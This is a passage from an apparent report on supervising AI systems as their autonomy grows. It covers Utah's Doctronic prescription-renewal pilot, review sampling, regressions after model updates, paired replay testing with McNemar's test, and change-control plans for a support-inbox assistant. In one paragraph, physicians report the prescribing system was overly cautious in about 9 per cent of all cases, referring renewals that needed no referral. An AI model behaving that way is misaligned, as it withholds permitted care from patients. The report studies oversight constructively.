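Malik works for Microsoft and doesn't say how many incidents there were, so readers can't tell how much evidence is behind "none". The paper also doesn't give the thresholds for promotion. The results may not carry over to a support team, either. Software tests the network after every repair and reverses the repair if the test fails, so the agents' work keeps producing evidence even when nobody is watching. A support team has no automatic test of whether a customer understood the reply.

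Utah has been slower to extend autonomy. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, according to TechTarget. The system asks patients about side effects and changes in their health, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a physician. It can't start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs at first.

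In the first phase, which covers 250 patients, a physician must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review renewals afterwards. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Physicians were still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

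The results for the first five months look good, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When they asked for more information instead, a second physician looked at the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one physician considered the renewal appropriate.

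The 91 per cent figure is the better guide because only the disagreements got a second opinion, which could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. The physicians worked for Doctronic and were reviewing its own system's recommendations, so they may have agreed more readily than independent reviewers would. The state has started an independent review. Even if all 250 patients in the first phase are unharmed, the rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 12 in every 1,000 patients, by the rule of three.

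Accounts of the second phase differ. Healthesystems says physicians will review every renewal afterwards, while Fierce Healthcare says the company will sample 10 per cent. If ten renewals in 1,000 were unsafe, a 10 per cent sample would miss all ten about one time in three, even if the reviewers never overlooked anything. Reviewing every renewal would find all ten, though the patients might already have taken the drugs.

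Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension in April, saying it had learned of the arrangement only after the system was live. The state has since formed a joint working group with the board. A company can avoid a similar dispute if, before approving a release, it consults the people who will have to deal with the mistakes. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more health pilots that the state announced in October. One is a second pilot for prescription renewals, in which prescribers again start by reviewing each refill before release and move to reviewing afterward only in later phases. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the agreements last 12 months and that the state has added a network of independent evaluators.

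### When the system or the work changes

A good record is evidence only about the configuration that produced it. Doctronic's physicians judged that the system had been overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it referred to them, or about 9 per cent of all cases. One of the company's founders told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more. That might help the patients in those cases, but a looser system could also approve some of the 19 per cent of all cases that physicians agreed it was right to refer. The earlier agreement rate wouldn't show how often that happened.

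Model updates are harder to judge because the vendor makes them and the company may not know what has changed. Larsen and Moghaddam cite an early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2024) by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, as evidence that a new version can behave worse than the old one. Newer models still have this problem. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge a document's relevance to a search, and counted the judgements that an older version got right and a newer one got wrong. With one set of instructions, the loss was 6.7 per cent from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and 2.3 per cent from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Another set produced much higher losses for nearly all the model families, so a vendor's assurance that an update is safe may not hold for a company with its own instructions.

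Refusing updates isn't a good answer either. Going back from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 would have lost 21.8 per cent of the newer version's correct judgements. But an update can improve the average and still cause new mistakes. In the support inbox, 960 of 1,000 drafts are sound. If an update spoiled 2.3 per cent of those and repaired 25 of the 40 faulty ones, the number of faulty drafts would fall from 40 to 37 a week. Of those 37, 22 would be replies that the old version got right, possibly on subjects that staff had stopped watching.

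*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls such a case a negative flip. It found no signal that reliably predicts, across different updates, which answers will flip. The managers therefore have to run both versions on the same messages and compare the results.

Suppose they replay 1,000 logged messages, and staff judge the new drafts by the same rules as the old ones:

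| | New version sound | New version faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Old version sound (960) | 930 | 30 |
| Old version faulty (40) | 12 | 28 |

The new version gets 58 drafts wrong, or 5.8 per cent, which is still below the pass mark. The 930 messages that both versions handled well and the 28 that both got wrong don't help to show which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 42. If the versions were equally good, about half of those would favour each one. With *b* messages that only the old version got right and *c* that only the new version got right, the test calculates

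(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 12)² / 42 = 7.7

A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and one as high as 7.7 less than 1 per cent of the time, so the new version is almost certainly worse on this kind of mail. If the managers had tested the versions on different sets of 1,000 messages and got the same error rates, 4 and 5.8 per cent, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Using the same messages for both versions removes the variation that comes from one set being harder than another.

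The method is even more efficient for sorting. If the two versions give the same urgency mark to 970 messages, staff need to label only the other 30, which takes each labeller half an hour instead of 17 hours. Labelling those 30 shows which version sorts better, but not how many urgent messages both miss. Drafts take longer because two versions almost never use the same words, so someone has to check the facts in every new draft.

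The replayed messages should not include any that were used to write or correct the instructions, because the old version has an unfair advantage on those. The managers also need a copy of the help pages as they were when the messages arrived. Otherwise the new version may look wrong only because a price has since changed.

A replay of old messages can't test the live connection or include questions about last week's product launch, so after a successful replay, the managers should run the new version silently for a week while the old one keeps working at its current level of autonomy. A week is long enough to reveal a serious failure but not a small one.

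This plan works only while the vendor still offers the old version. Vendors often retire a model within a year or two of release, and some hosted assistants change without giving the customer a choice. The company should look for a contract with a notice period longer than its retest takes. If the old version becomes unavailable before the retest is finished, the new one should start at approve-each. *Soei* (2026) proposes monitoring coding agents and automatically demoting an agent when its results on replayed cases or live work cross a threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

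### Retesting everything or agreeing a change plan

Repeating the whole trial after every change is the safest response, but the assistant would then hardly ever work alone. With four model updates a year, twelve-week trials would take up 48 weeks. The managers would be tempted to skip the trial whenever a change looked small.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to medical software in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes which changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new review.

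A plan for the support inbox could be much shorter:

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What the managers do |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected fact in the help pages | Replies on that subject | Replay old questions about it |
| Rewritten instructions | Every job that uses them | Replay both jobs |
| New model version | Both jobs | Replay both jobs, then run silently for a week |
| New tool or permission | Whether the assistant will misuse it | Write a new job statement and run a new trial |
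| New product, or a rush of complaints | Error rates measured on the old mix of messages | Check every reply about the new subject until there are enough to judge |

A change in the mix of messages is the easiest kind to overlook, because nobody at the company decides to make it. A rush of complaints, for example, can push the overall error rate above the pass mark even if the configuration stays the same. The software can check for this by comparing each week's mix of messages with the mix during the trial.

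A change plan works only for changes that somebody foresaw, and it can let quality decline gradually. Suppose the plan accepts any update that raises the share of faulty drafts by at most half a percentage point. Five such updates could raise that share from 4 to 6.5 per cent, above the pass mark, even though each one passed its test. Each new version should therefore have to meet the original pass mark as well as pass the comparison with the previous version.
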